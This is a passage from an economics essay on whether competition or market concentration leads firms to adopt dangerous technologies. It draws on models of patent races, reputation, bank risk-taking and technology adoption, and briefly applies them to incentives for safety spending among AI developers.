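Defenders of the classical view can accept most of this and reply that slack is temporary. A firm can spend its surplus on a clean furnace, but it has that surplus because rivals have not yet caught up. Dutta and Radner's own model partly supports this reply. If rivals can copy the best technology after a delay, firms' potential returns are closer together than if they can never copy it, which leaves less surplus to spend. With no delay, the surplus disappears and investors fund only profit maximisers.

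In the model, any delay leaves some surplus, and in a real industry new inventions keep putting some firms ahead of others. The firms that are ahead are also the most likely to decide whether a dangerous technology enters the market at all. Marx's innovator was not losing money and could have kept the old method, at least until a competitor had the same idea.

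## Two opposed views of market concentration

If competition forces owners to abandon their scruples once rivals catch up, an industry with fewer rivals might be safer. Economists disagree about whether concentration, the degree to which a few firms dominate a market, has this effect, and both sides have good arguments. Governments can influence concentration by permitting or blocking mergers, so the answer has practical consequences.

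### More to lose

Suppose a furnace carries a 5% chance of an accident that would ruin its owner. The expected loss is 5 for a firm worth 100 and 1 for a firm worth 20. If the furnace would save either firm 3, the small firm installs it and the large firm doesn't. The large firm has more future "rents" to lose, which is economists' term for profits beyond what a firm needs to stay in business. Economists have tested this argument mainly on banks.

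Size alone doesn't make a firm careful. A large mill has more to lose from a new furnace, but it usually has more to gain too, because it makes more cloth. If the furnace raised any firm's value by a tenth, a firm worth 100 would gain 10 and a firm worth 20 would gain 2, and both would install it. A lack of rivals gives a firm a stronger reason for caution when it lets the firm earn more on each roll of cloth. The furnace still saves the same amount per roll, but the firm risks a larger profit to get that saving.

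A monopolist also takes into account more of the harm that a risk poses to its industry. Suppose an accident at one mill would scare buyers away from every mill and cost the industry 50. If there were five equal mills, each would consider only its own loss of 10, while a monopolist would consider the full 50. But even a monopolist would ignore the harm to people living downwind.

### Slower to adopt

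Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new technology than an inventor who can sell it to a competitive industry. A monopolist that earns 10 a year and would earn 16 with a new process gains only 6, because the 16 replaces the 10 it already had. Economists call this the replacement effect. An outsider who could take over the whole market with the same process would gain 16. If the process cost its user 8 a year in damages, the outsider would adopt it and the monopolist would not.

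The effect also applies to improvements too small to win anyone the whole market. Suppose buyers take ten rolls of cloth at £10 each, and one roll fewer for every pound added to the price. A roll costs £10 to make, and an invention cuts that to £8. Competing mills sell ten rolls at cost, so the inventor can charge them £2 a roll to use the invention and collect £20. A monopolist without the invention sells five rolls at £15 and makes £25. With the invention, it sells six rolls at £14 and makes £36, a gain of only £11.

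Arrow assumed that the monopolist was safe from challengers and that the invention was a cheaper way to make an existing product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking can reverse for new products. In one of its models, a monopolist that would sell both the old and new products gains more from innovating than a newcomer that would compete with the old product's seller, but only if the new product is better. The replacement effect can also delay safer technologies. For example, a monopolist that already has most of its potential customers gains little by advertising a cleaner furnace.

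Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert found that a pure monopoly makes technical progress slower than is efficient, while competition for patents can make it too fast. When a technology is dangerous, slow progress also has a benefit if somebody uses the time to make the technology safer.

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms can plan further ahead because they have some freedom from immediate competitive pressure. Such a firm could pay for safety research that earns nothing this year. But Schumpeter expected large firms to use that freedom for innovation, nearly the opposite of Arrow's prediction. He also denied that a monopolist could relax for long, since a rival with a better product might displace it.

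### Customers who can leave

The case for competition starts with customers' ability to switch sellers. If a heater catches fire, its owner can buy the next one from another maker, but only if there is another maker. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough to make a seller keep its promises. They assumed that no court would enforce the promises and that managers placed no value on honesty for its own sake.

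Suppose a safe heater costs £50 to make and a dangerous one, which looks the same in the shop, costs £40. People replace their heaters every year. If a firm sells dangerous heaters, every buyer knows by the following year and never trusts it again. Strong competition pushes the price of a safe heater down to £50. An honest firm then makes no profit, while a firm that passes off dangerous heaters as safe makes £10 on each for one year, so every firm does this. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay more than £40, so nobody makes the safe heater, even if many people would have paid for it.

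To stay honest, a firm needs a profit that it would lose by cheating. If it sells the same number of heaters either way, the price must be at least

*P* = *c*ₛ + *r*(*c*ₛ − *c*ᵤ)

where *c*ₛ is the cost of a safe heater, *c*ᵤ is the cost of an unsafe one, and *r* is the interest rate over the time between one purchase and the next. At 5% a year, the price has to be £50.50, and a buyer who understands this will treat a lower price as a warning. If people replaced their heaters, and learned of the danger, only every ten years, the interest over that time would come to about 63% and the price would have to be about £56.30.

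This supports the case for concentration, since a firm that makes no profit has no reason to protect its name. But firms can earn the necessary profit even when there are many of them. In Klein and Leffler's account, new firms enter the trade until the extra 50p on each heater only just pays for spending such as advertising, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit the shop, all of which are worth little to a firm that has lost its customers. A trade can therefore contain many firms that each earn only a normal return and still have a reason to protect their names.

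The threat of losing customers doesn't always keep a firm honest. If buyers can't tell who made a faulty heater, they may avoid all heaters, and the firm that made it suffers only part of the loss. And if everyone knows when a firm will close, no price is high enough to keep it honest. In its final year it has no later sales to protect, so buyers won't trust it. That leaves it with nothing to protect the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A firm racing for one very large prize may also have little reason to stay honest if winning would make its reputation with present customers unimportant.

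### One supplier and one design

A monopolist's customers have no other seller to turn to. John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life", and a manager who wants one may neglect the boiler. A government may also feel unable to let the only supplier of something important go bankrupt. Suppose a firm is worth 100, and the government would rescue it four times out of five without any loss to the owners. A 5% chance of ruin then costs them 1 on average instead of 5, the same as for the owners of the firm worth 20.

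A market that depends on one supplier often depends on one design too. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Enough large organisations used CrowdStrike's software for one mistake to affect all of them on the same morning, even though the company was far from a monopolist.

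However, adding independent designs makes it less likely that all of them fail but more likely that at least one does. If each design has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw and everyone uses the same one, there is a 5% chance that it fails everywhere. If five firms with independent designs each supply a fifth of the market, the chance that all five fail is about three in ten million, but the chance that at least one fails is about 23%. Variety is therefore better when the main danger is that everything stops at once, while a single design is better when one failure anywhere would be a disaster for everybody, as long as its owner is at least as careful as the five firms would have been.

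### Firms that build on somebody else's AI model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. These accidents cost the agencies money, and more safety training makes them rarer. The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for, then bargains with each agency over its fee. The agencies then choose how much training to add and how much to sell.

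In this model the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so it gains much more than the industry does. Suppose there are five agencies and their services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0, unrelated, to 1, identical). Tsoy's formulas then imply that an agency's profit is about 2.3 times as sensitive to its own accident costs as the industry's total profit is. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, each agency uses about one and a half times as much data as would be best for the industry.

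More competitors don't always make the chatbots safer. Under the same assumptions, each agency would use about a third less safety data if there were ten agencies than if there were two, because each would sell less and so gain less from making its chatbot safer. This comparison applies while the agencies do some of the training themselves. With enough agencies, the provider may do all the training, because one round benefits every agency. If it does, adding more agencies raises the level of safety.

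The provider may still spend less on training than would be best for the industry. It bargains with each agency separately, so it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. The agencies would all gain by jointly paying for more training, but separate bargaining doesn't lead them to do so.

The number of providers matters less, because when Tsoy extends the model to several of them, competition lowers their fees but doesn't change spending on safety. The model is therefore little reason to want or fear concentration among the companies that train AI models. It covers only lesser errors that more data can steadily reduce, and excludes catastrophes.

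### A monopolist with a challenger

Arrow's monopolist could wait because no other firm could adopt the process. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982) considered a monopolist that might lose a race to a newcomer. Suppose again that the monopolist earns 10 and would earn 16 with the new process. If the newcomer adopted it first, each would earn 5. Getting the process first is therefore worth 11 to the monopolist (16 minus 5) but only 5 to the newcomer, which would otherwise earn nothing. The monopolist has the stronger motive whenever one firm alone would earn more than the two firms together, as it would here (16 against 5 + 5).

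Economists call this pre-emption, which here means adopting early to keep a rival from adopting first. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, describes Gilbert and Newbery as arguing that a monopolist will outspend its rivals even if the rivals are better at research.

Pre-emption can lead a monopolist to adopt a dangerous process when a newcomer has less to lose from an accident. If either firm would have to pay 8 in damages, the newcomer won't adopt the process to earn 5, so the monopolist has nobody to pre-empt. But suppose the newcomer would pay only 3, because it owns little that a court could seize. It would then adopt the process and keep 2. The monopolist would still have to pay 8, and would rather go on earning 10 without the process. With the newcomer ready to adopt, however, the monopolist gets 8 by adopting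 first and only 5 by letting the newcomer in, so it adopts.

The monopolist could prevent this by patenting the process. It could then keep the newcomer out without using the process itself, and go on earning 10, less the cost of the patent. Stiglitz and colleagues found that competition can lead to such "sleeping patents", where a firm invents something well before anyone uses it. The danger is greater in markets where a firm can keep rivals out only by reaching customers first.

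Other economists soon showed that Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on particular assumptions. According to Salant, it holds only if firms cannot sell their patents. If they can, the better researcher wins the race and might then sell the patent to the monopolist, which has the most to gain from owning it. Jennifer Reinganum replied in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* that the monopolist will invest less than its challenger if the timing of success is uncertain and the winner would take a large enough share of the market. The monopolist goes on earning 10 until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry, and under those two conditions the replacement effect outweighs the motive to pre-empt.

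*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* notes that when spending is certain to produce results, even a tiny lead lets one firm pre-empt the other. The leader is less secure if a follower can jump ahead. Pre-emption is therefore most plausible when research is predictable, leads last, and the first firm to finish can shut the others out.

### The firm that is behind

Suppose a leader is one step ahead of its rival and will advance one more step before the contest ends. The rival can choose a safe project that moves it forward one step, or a risky one that has a one-in-three chance of moving it three steps and otherwise doesn't move it at all. Both projects average one step. The rival is certain to lose with the safe project but has a one-in-three chance of winning with the risky one.

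Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader in a long race chooses the safe technology and the firm behind chooses the risky one. Cabral and Anderson, in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, reach a similar result in a model where players control how variable their progress is but not its average speed. In that model, patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead.

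The risk in these models is that a firm's own project will fail. It endangers other people only if the faster project is also more dangerous, for example because the firm saved time by skipping tests. Models of AI races add that danger explicitly. When faster projects are more dangerous, a market with a strong leader and a weak follower could be less safe than a market with two equal firms, even though it is more concentrated. Merging the leader and the follower would remove the follower's reason to gamble, but taking customers away from the follower might strengthen that reason.

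A follower may also choose a different kind of project from the leader's. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), the follower picks a less promising line of research because the leader's line would offer less chance of overtaking. This kind of rivalry can give an industry a variety of designs, which protects it against a flaw in any one design, but some of the designs will be worse than the leader's.

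### Where the harm falls

The argument from rents at stake assumes that courts, regulators or lost sales penalize a firm for the harm it causes. If accidents cost firms nothing, a firm worth 100 has no more reason to be careful than one worth 20. The argument from competition assumes that buyers care about the harm, discover it in time and know which firm caused it.

Buyers of a heater that catches fire meet these conditions reasonably well, but buyers of cloth from a smoky mill hardly meet them, because a customer in another town neither breathes the smoke nor sees any trace of it in the cloth. If many mills compete for his business, he gets cheaper cloth from dirtier furnaces. A monopolist would charge him more and sell less, so it would burn less coal. But it would have no reason to use a clean furnace instead of a cheaper dirty one unless somebody made it pay for the smoke.

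Making firms pay for accidents doesn't always make them safer, however. Tsoy considers a law that makes the AI provider liable. If the provider only takes over part of what the agencies already pay, safety stays the same, because the provider raises its fees to match. If the law covers harm that neither the provider nor the agencies paid for before, spending on safety rises when training can prevent most of that harm. When training can prevent little of it, spending can fall, because the product earns less and there is less profit to protect.

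## What a firm loses by holding back

The views described so far disagree about how much business a firm loses by refusing a technology, and how soon. We can't settle this with invented mills. Economists have rarely measured the loss directly, but they have measured several related things, including how far a firm can fall behind its rivals and stay in business.

### How laggards survive

A plant can lag surprisingly far behind others in its industry, according to *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010), a review of research on why some businesses produce more than others from the same resources. In the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile with the same measured labour, equipment and materials. If a roll of cloth costs £5.20 to make at the more productive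 plant, it costs about £10 at the less productive one. In China and India, the average ratio is more than five.

Syverson uses a model to explain why the better plant doesn't take all the business. As a plant expands, its costs eventually rise or it has to cut its price to find more buyers. Suppose each mill can make 100 rolls a week before its costs climb steeply, and the town wants 1,000. The town needs ten mills, so the price must be high enough to keep the tenth-best mill open. If that mill's costs are £10 a roll and the price is £10, it breaks even, while a mill with costs of £5.20 makes £480 a week. A clean furnace that added 50p to the cost of each roll would cut that profit by £50. The same furnace would close the tenth mill if another mill were ready to sell at £10 in its place.

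The large productivity gaps between plants show that the most productive firms have room to refuse a technology, but not that the least productive do. Syverson reports that less productive businesses are more likely to close in almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied. Plants keep on average about 60 to 80% of their productivity lead or lag from one year to the next, so half of a lag would disappear in roughly one to three years. A firm that refused a technology for good might stay behind for much longer.

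Productivity is also only part of what keeps a firm open. Most researchers see a plant's sales revenue but not its prices, so a plant that charges a lot can look efficient. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could see prices and quantities separately. They found that efficiency and demand both affect survival, and that earlier work had understated both effects by mixing them. A firm can therefore be profitable enough to survive without being especially efficient. If buyers will pay 50p more for a roll of clean cloth, the clean furnace costs its owner nothing. But refusing a technology can also reduce demand if it leaves a firm's product worse than its rivals'.

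### When a protected industry meets a rival

A firm that can lag behind its rivals and survive today might not be able to if competition became stronger. Holmes and Schmitz (2010), in *Competition and Productivity*, reviewed studies of industries where competition had changed sharply. In most of these industries, more competition raised productivity, and much of the gain came from surviving plants becoming more productive rather than from unproductive plants closing.

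Iron ore is one of the clearest cases. For nearly a century, mines in Minnesota and nearby areas supplied Great Lakes steelmakers without foreign competition, because ore is expensive to ship relative to its price. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz, 2005) describes how that protection ended. In 1978, Brazilian ore would have cost over 20% more than local ore in Chicago. Then steel production collapsed in Europe and North America, the price of ore in Europe fell, and by the early 1980s Brazilian ore would have cost over 20% less.

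The mines had been wasting a great deal of labour. Machine operators weren't allowed to make even simple repairs and had to wait for a specialist. There were nearly thirty classes of repair worker, each restricted to its own jobs. During the crisis, the mines calculated that they would need two fewer repair workers for every five operators allowed to help with repairs. With a quarter of Minnesota's mines mothballed, unions and managers relaxed the rules. Output per hour in the Minnesota industry rose by 121.5% between 1980 and 1987, without any major new technology. Improvements within mines accounted for 77% of the gain and closures for 6%.

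*Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity* (2002), which Schmitz wrote with Galdón-Sánchez, compares ore producers around the Atlantic with those around the Pacific. Steel production fell by about a third around the Atlantic but very little around the Pacific. Most Atlantic ore producers doubled their output per hour, while Pacific producers gained little. A general improvement in mining is therefore unlikely to explain what happened in Minnesota.

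The Minnesota mines had competed with one another before the crisis, but all of them dealt with the same union and paid similar local taxes. When Inland Steel opened a new mine in the late 1970s, its union contract was essentially the same as the others. The contract worked much like a rule binding all the mines, and they could keep it until they faced a competitor that wasn't bound by it.

Ready-mix concrete shows a similar pattern. Matthew Backus found that concrete producers' productivity responded directly to competition, and found no evidence that stronger competition drove out more of the weak plants. Alchian's account, in which firms change little and the wrong ones disappear, fits neither industry well, because competition mainly changed how the surviving firms worked. This makes it less likely that an owner could keep his scruples while the market slowly removed other firms. Still,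 the mine managers presumably had no wish to keep the old repair rules, so the speed with which they dropped them is weak evidence of how quickly a manager would give up a precaution he believed in.

### Losing business and wanting to be first

The mines reacted to a rival that was already cheaper, but a firm may also adopt a technology early to get ahead. Economists who study the timing of adoption distinguish two motives for this. The first is to take business from a rival that hasn't adopted yet. The second is to adopt before the rival does, which may lead the firm to move even sooner.

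Suppose two mills each earn 10 a year. If one converts to a new process, it earns 13 and the other earns 8. Once both have converted, each earns 10 again. Converting costs 50 today but gets cheaper, falling to 32 after two years, 4.5 after seven, 2 after eight and nothing after ten. (The cost after *t* years is (10 − *t*)²/2, and the example ignores interest.)

| | First mill converts after | Second mill converts after | Combined profit over ten years |
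|---|---|---|---|
| One owner has both mills | 9 years | never | 200.5 |
| Two owners, dates fixed in advance | 7 years | 8 years | 194.5 |
| Two owners, each racing to be first | 2 years | 8 years | 172 |
| Two owners, both waiting | 10 years | 10 years | 200 |

A single owner gains only 1 a year by converting one mill, because most of its new business comes from his other mill. He waits until another year's delay would save him less than 1. With two owners, the first to convert gains 3 a year and ignores his rival's loss of 2, so he converts after seven years. Jennifer Reinganum (1981) studied this case, in which firms commit to dates in advance, and showed that even identical firms will choose different dates.

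In Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's (1985) model, firms can watch each other and change their plans. Over the ten years, the mill that converts after seven years makes 98.5 and the mill that follows makes 96, so the follower would rather go first. It can do so by converting slightly earlier, but then its rival has the same reason to move earlier still. The first conversion keeps moving earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. In the example, this happens when the first mill converts after two years, and each mill makes 86. Rivalry has brought the first conversion forward by seven years, two because of the business a mill can take and five because of the race to be first.

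Fudenberg and Tirole also found that racing isn't always the only equilibrium. If the two owners in this example expect each other to wait, each makes 100 by waiting the full ten years. An owner who converted any earlier would make less, because his rival would follow before the new process had paid for itself. This is the matching game with the choice spread over time.

Both owners in the example know exactly what the process will do. Hoppe's *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* also surveys models in which a new technology's value is uncertain. A mill may then do better to let its rival go first and see whether the machine works and, if the technology is dangerous, whether it causes an accident.

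### Scanners and disk drives

Hospitals provide a test because patients can often choose between hospitals, and an expensive machine may attract them. Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in a paper also called *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, studied when American hospitals bought MRI scanners. He estimated what a scanner cost and earned by comparing adoption dates between hospitals with different demand and different numbers of rivals. He then used the estimated model to separate the effect of lost business from the effect of racing to be first. He found that competition changed adoption dates and hospitals' earnings substantially, mostly through lost business, whereas the race to be first accounted for most of the haste in the example of the mills.

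Hospitals' purchases of surgical robots give some idea of how much business can shift to a firm that adopts a new technology. In *Technology Adoption and Market Allocation*, Horn, Sacarny and Zhou compared changes at hospitals that bought a robot with changes at hospitals that hadn't yet bought one. Buying a robot raised a hospital's prostate cancer admissions by about 80%. Neighbouring hospitals may have lost fewer patients than the buyer gained, since some of the new patients might otherwise have had no surgery at all.

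The disk drive industry shows how a firm's own products can hold it back. Desktop computers used 5.25-inch drives in the 1980s, and 3.5-inch drives replaced them in the 1990s. Companies already selling the older drives were slower than newcomers to introduce the new ones. They might have been slow because the new drives would take sales from their old ones (the replacement effect), or because innovation cost them more. The motive to pre-empt rivals, however, should have made them faster.

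In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), Igami measured these forces using trade reports on drive makers from 1981 to 1998. He estimated how readily buyers would swap one kind of drive for the other, what firms earned with different numbers of competitors, and what it cost to introduce the new drive. He then simulated the industry with firms ignoring one motive at a time. The replacement effect explained at least 57% of the gap between established firms and newcomers. It outweighed a strong motive to pre-empt, and the established firms were slow even though they could innovate more cheaply.

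These companies held back because they could keep earning money from the old drive for years. But a company that never adopted the new drive eventually had to leave the business, and those that made only 5.25-inch drives had disappeared by about 2000.

### Cash machines and the number of rivals

Hannan and McDowell (1984), in *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, found that larger banks, and banks in more concentrated local markets, were more likely to adopt cash machines in any given period, other things being equal. The replacement effect alone would have led banks in concentrated markets to adopt late. Hannan and McDowell (1987) also found that a bank became more likely to install the machines once its rivals had them. Banks had some reason to worry about their rivals' machines, since Hannan and McDowell (1990), in *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure*, found signs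 that cash machines drew customers away from competitors.

Concentration didn't always have this effect. In *Behind the Diffusion Curve*, another analysis of cash machines, concentration sped up adoption only while few banks in a market had the machines. Levin, Levin and Meisel (1987), in *Dynamic Analysis of the Adoption of a New Technology*, found that food stores that bought optical scanners early tended to be in less concentrated markets. So we can't tell how fast a technology will spread just from the number of competitors.

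One reason may be that pre-emption depends on whether an early move can change how many firms end up in the market. Gil, Houde and colleagues use this idea in *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* to test for pre-emption among American drive-in cinemas between 1945 and 1957. Investors could be fairly sure how many cinemas a very small or very large town would have, so opening early could keep a competitor out only in mid-sized towns.

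### What a month's delay costs

Hardly any of the technologies in the adoption studies seriously harmed outsiders. Hospitals had no moral reason to refuse a scanner, so the speed at which they bought one does not show how long a hospital with a moral objection would have held out. The studies also cover firms that were deciding when to buy, whereas an owner with a moral objection may never want to. And a hospital that was late could buy its scanner from a manufacturer, while an AI company that falls behind may have to develop the missing capability itself.

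For a frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, the most useful figure would be the customers and revenue it loses for each month it delays a release, along with how many of those customers later return. Suppose a developer earns £100 million a month and loses 2% of its remaining customers in each month of a three-month delay. By the end it has lost about £12 million in revenue. The losses stop there if all those customers return when the new model comes out, but if none do, the developer keeps losing nearly £6 million a month, or more than £200 million over the next three years. Even the larger loss might not threaten a company with ample reserves, but a smaller loss could ruin a company that needs to show investors rapid growth.

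AI developers have sometimes delayed releases, but comparing a developer's revenue before and after a delay isn't enough to show how much revenue it lost by waiting. A developer may delay because its new model is disappointing, in which case it would have lost customers even if it had released the model on time. Delays caused by something else, such as a safety test that took longer than planned, would be better evidence, especially if rivals released comparable models in the meantime.

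## Whether more competition made other risky industries more dangerous

Bank failures, exhaust fumes and reactor accidents hurt outsiders far more than hospital scanners or disk drives do. Economists have compared how firms in industries with these risks behave under stronger and weaker competition. They have studied banks the most, because banks fail often enough to provide data and governments have frequently changed the rules on how banks may compete.

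### When a bank gambles

A bank borrows from depositors and lends the money at a higher rate. If enough of its loans go bad, the owners lose their investment, and the depositors or the government that insures them bear the remaining losses. Even an owner who doesn't care about depositors may lend carefully to keep the bank's future profits.

*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) shows when this motive is strong enough. In the model, a bank can make prudent loans or gamble on loans that pay more if they succeed but less on average. If the gamble fails, the regulator closes the bank and the owners lose its franchise value, which is what its expected future profits are worth today.

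Suppose a bank's prudent loans earn 8% a year. Risky loans earn 12% nine times out of ten, but one time in ten the bank gets back only £60 of every £100 and closes. The owner values £1 next year at 90p now. If the bank pays depositors 3%, prudent lending makes £5 a year on each £100 of deposits, and risky lending makes £8.10 on average. Risky lending would earn the owner £3.10 more this year, but with a one-in-ten chance of losing future profits worth £45. That is an average loss of £4.50, which is more than the gain, so he lends prudently.

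Now suppose competition for deposits pushes the rate up to 6%. Prudent lending makes £2 and gambling £5.40, so the gain from gambling is £3.40. The future profits at risk are now worth only £18, so the risk costs him £1.80, and he gambles. The gain from gambling has hardly changed, but the bank has much less to lose. In general, the bank lends prudently as long as

*G* − *P* ≤ (1 − *θ*)*δV*

where *G* and *P* are a year's expected profits from gambling and from prudent lending, *θ* is the chance that the gamble succeeds, *δ* is the weight on next year's money, and *V* is the value of a bank that always lends prudently. With these numbers, the two sides are equal when depositors get 4.4%. If competition pushes the rate far enough, the model has no equilibrium in which every bank is prudent.

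Regulators usually respond by making owners put more of their own money into the bank. Suppose owners must add £10 for every £100 of deposits, and that this money costs them 12% a year. The highest deposit rate at which the bank stays prudent then rises from 4.4% to about 4.8%. But the requirement also reduces future profits, so owners have less reason to protect the bank. For a more patient owner, who counts next year's £1 as 96p, the same requirement lowers that maximum rate from about 6.6% to 6.5%.

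Hellmann and colleagues recommend adding a legal ceiling on deposit rates. Without one, a bank that means to gamble earns more on each deposit than a prudent bank, so it gains by offering depositors slightly higher rates than its rivals. Limiting the number of banks raises franchise value but still lets each bank do this, so in the model a common ceiling works better than concentration. In practice, American banks that couldn't raise their rates in the 1960s and 1970s competed with free toasters and new branches, which used up some of the profit that the ceiling was supposed to protect.

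### When its borrowers gamble

In that model the bank chooses how much risk to take. *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) describes mechanisms that instead make banks riskier as their markets become more concentrated. In the best known of these, a bank with few rivals can charge more for loans, and a borrower who owes more interest may take more risk to pay it.

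Suppose a mill owner borrows £100 and can spend it on one of two projects. The safe project returns £120 for certain, and the risky one returns £130 half the time and otherwise nothing, in which case he defaults. If competing banks charge 6% interest, the safe project leaves him £14 and the risky one £12 on average. If a monopolist charges 14%, the safe project leaves him £6 and the risky one £8 on average, so he chooses the risky one.

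Cheaper loans also leave a bank with less income to cover its losses. Suppose a bank lends £100 of deposits to each of 100 borrowers, pays its depositors 3%, and four borrowers default and repay nothing. At a loan rate of 14%, the interest from the other 96 borrowers covers the losses and the deposit interest with £644 to spare. At 6%, the bank is £124 short. So competition reduces the number of defaults but leaves the bank less able to absorb them. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, combined the two effects and generally found a U-shaped relation between the number of banks and the risk of failure. When a few competitors join a monopolist, banks become less likely to fail, but beyond some number of banks, further competition makes failure more likely.

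A bank can also become both more careful and more fragile. In the *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* model, thin margins bring banks closer to failure, and they may respond by making safer loans, but more of them still fail because the lost income outweighs the extra caution. An industry under pressure could therefore become more dangerous to the public even as its managers take more care.

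### What happened to banks

American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years, but banks began to get into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether growing competition was the reason. His data, described in an earlier version of the paper (Keeley 1988), covered 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. As *Sources of Bank Charter Values* explains, he measured franchise value as the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets to their value in its accounts. He found that banks with a higher ratio held more capital and paid lower interest on large deposits, a sign that the market thought them safer.

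The savings and loan crisis that followed cost an estimated $180 billion, or 3.2% of American GDP. One of the main changes before it was the end of the legal ceiling on deposit rates, which fits the model of gambling banks. But governments that free interest rates often also let banks enter riskier kinds of business, and Hellmann and colleagues point out that few of them strengthened supervision to match. We therefore can't tell from the crisis how much of the damage competition alone caused.

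Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, found the opposite. In samples of about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 other countries, the banks facing more competition were less likely to fail. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2006) had blamed the disagreement in previous research on studies that measured either risk or competition well, but not both. Samantas (2013), in *Bank competition and financial (in)stability in Europe*, found that European Union banks from 2002 to 2010 were soundest at an intermediate level of market power, which fits the U-shaped model.

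Havránek and Žigraiová (2015), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, gathered 598 estimates from 31 studies and converted them to partial correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two things move together after allowing for other influences. A positive value means that more competition goes with more stability. The average was −0.001, or −0.012 when each study counted equally. By a common standard in economics, even 0.07 is small. They found signs that researchers had left out some results favourable to competition, and correcting for this raised the average to at most 0.065.

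*Another Look at “Bank Competition and Financial Stability”* (Bandaranayake, Das and Reed, 2019) repeated Havránek and Žigraiová's analysis and added 762 estimates from 35 further studies. The average across all 1,360 estimates was again close to zero. This could mean that competition has no effect on banks' safety, or that it makes some banks safer and others more dangerous, as in the U-shaped model. Havránek and Žigraiová also say that the opposing effects may cancel out, or that existing data and methods may be too weak to find an effect.

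Bank failures also change competition. When weak banks close or sell themselves to stronger ones, the market becomes more concentrated, and a researcher may mistake this result of a crisis for its cause. Changes in the law help researchers separate cause from result because they can alter the competition a bank faces for reasons unrelated to that bank.

Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, measured competition using the dates when American states let in banks from other states in the 1980s and 1990s, and each bank's distance from those states. A bank close to a newly opened border could expect more new rivals than one farther away. They found that stronger competition made banks materially riskier and reduced their profits and franchise values, as Keeley's explanation requires.

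A nineteenth-century rule allows an even cleaner comparison. Opening a national bank in an American town of up to 6,000 people required $50,000 of capital, but in a slightly larger town the minimum was $100,000. When a census put a town just over the 6,000 limit, its existing banks could keep operating with the capital they had, but a new competitor needed the higher amount. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, compared banks in towns on either side of the limit. Where entry was easier, banks lent more and local business grew, but the banks also took more risk and failed more often. Federal deposit insurance did not yet exist, so insurance cannot be the only reason that competition leads banks to take more risk.

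Yet American deregulation sometimes made lending safer. Jayaratne and Strahan (1998), in *Entry Restrictions, Industry Evolution, and Dynamic Efficiency*, found that loan losses fell sharply after states allowed banks to open branches statewide. Better-run banks could take business from worse ones, and a bank with branches in many towns depended less on any one local economy. The natural experiments are stronger evidence than most of the correlations in the meta-analyses, and on balance they suggest that the threat of new rivals makes a bank take more risk. They do not show that competition must make the whole industry riskier, since the risky banks may lose business to better ones.

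### Customers who want the harm hidden

Bank depositors would prefer their bank to survive, but a driver getting an emissions test usually wants a certificate, and if the car is dirty, other people breathe most of the exhaust. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which helps explain why an inspector would be lenient. The state restricted what stations could charge, so they had few lawful ways to attract drivers, and new stations especially seem to have used leniency to do so.

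Credit ratings have a similar weakness. A company that sells bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them, and it wants a high rating even though investors need an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, until Fitch grew into a serious rival. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, compared industries and years in which Fitch's market share differed. Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted default less well.

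Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, challenged this result. They argued that Fitch might have grown most in industries that had higher ratings for other reasons. Once they accounted for lasting differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. Competition raised standards in the market for insurers' ratings. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that when Standard & Poor's entered this market, which A.M. Best had dominated, it required more financial strength than Best did for a similar rating. Insurers that could meet the stricter standard had a reason to pay for a second rating, because it would distinguish them from weaker insurers with the same grade from Best.

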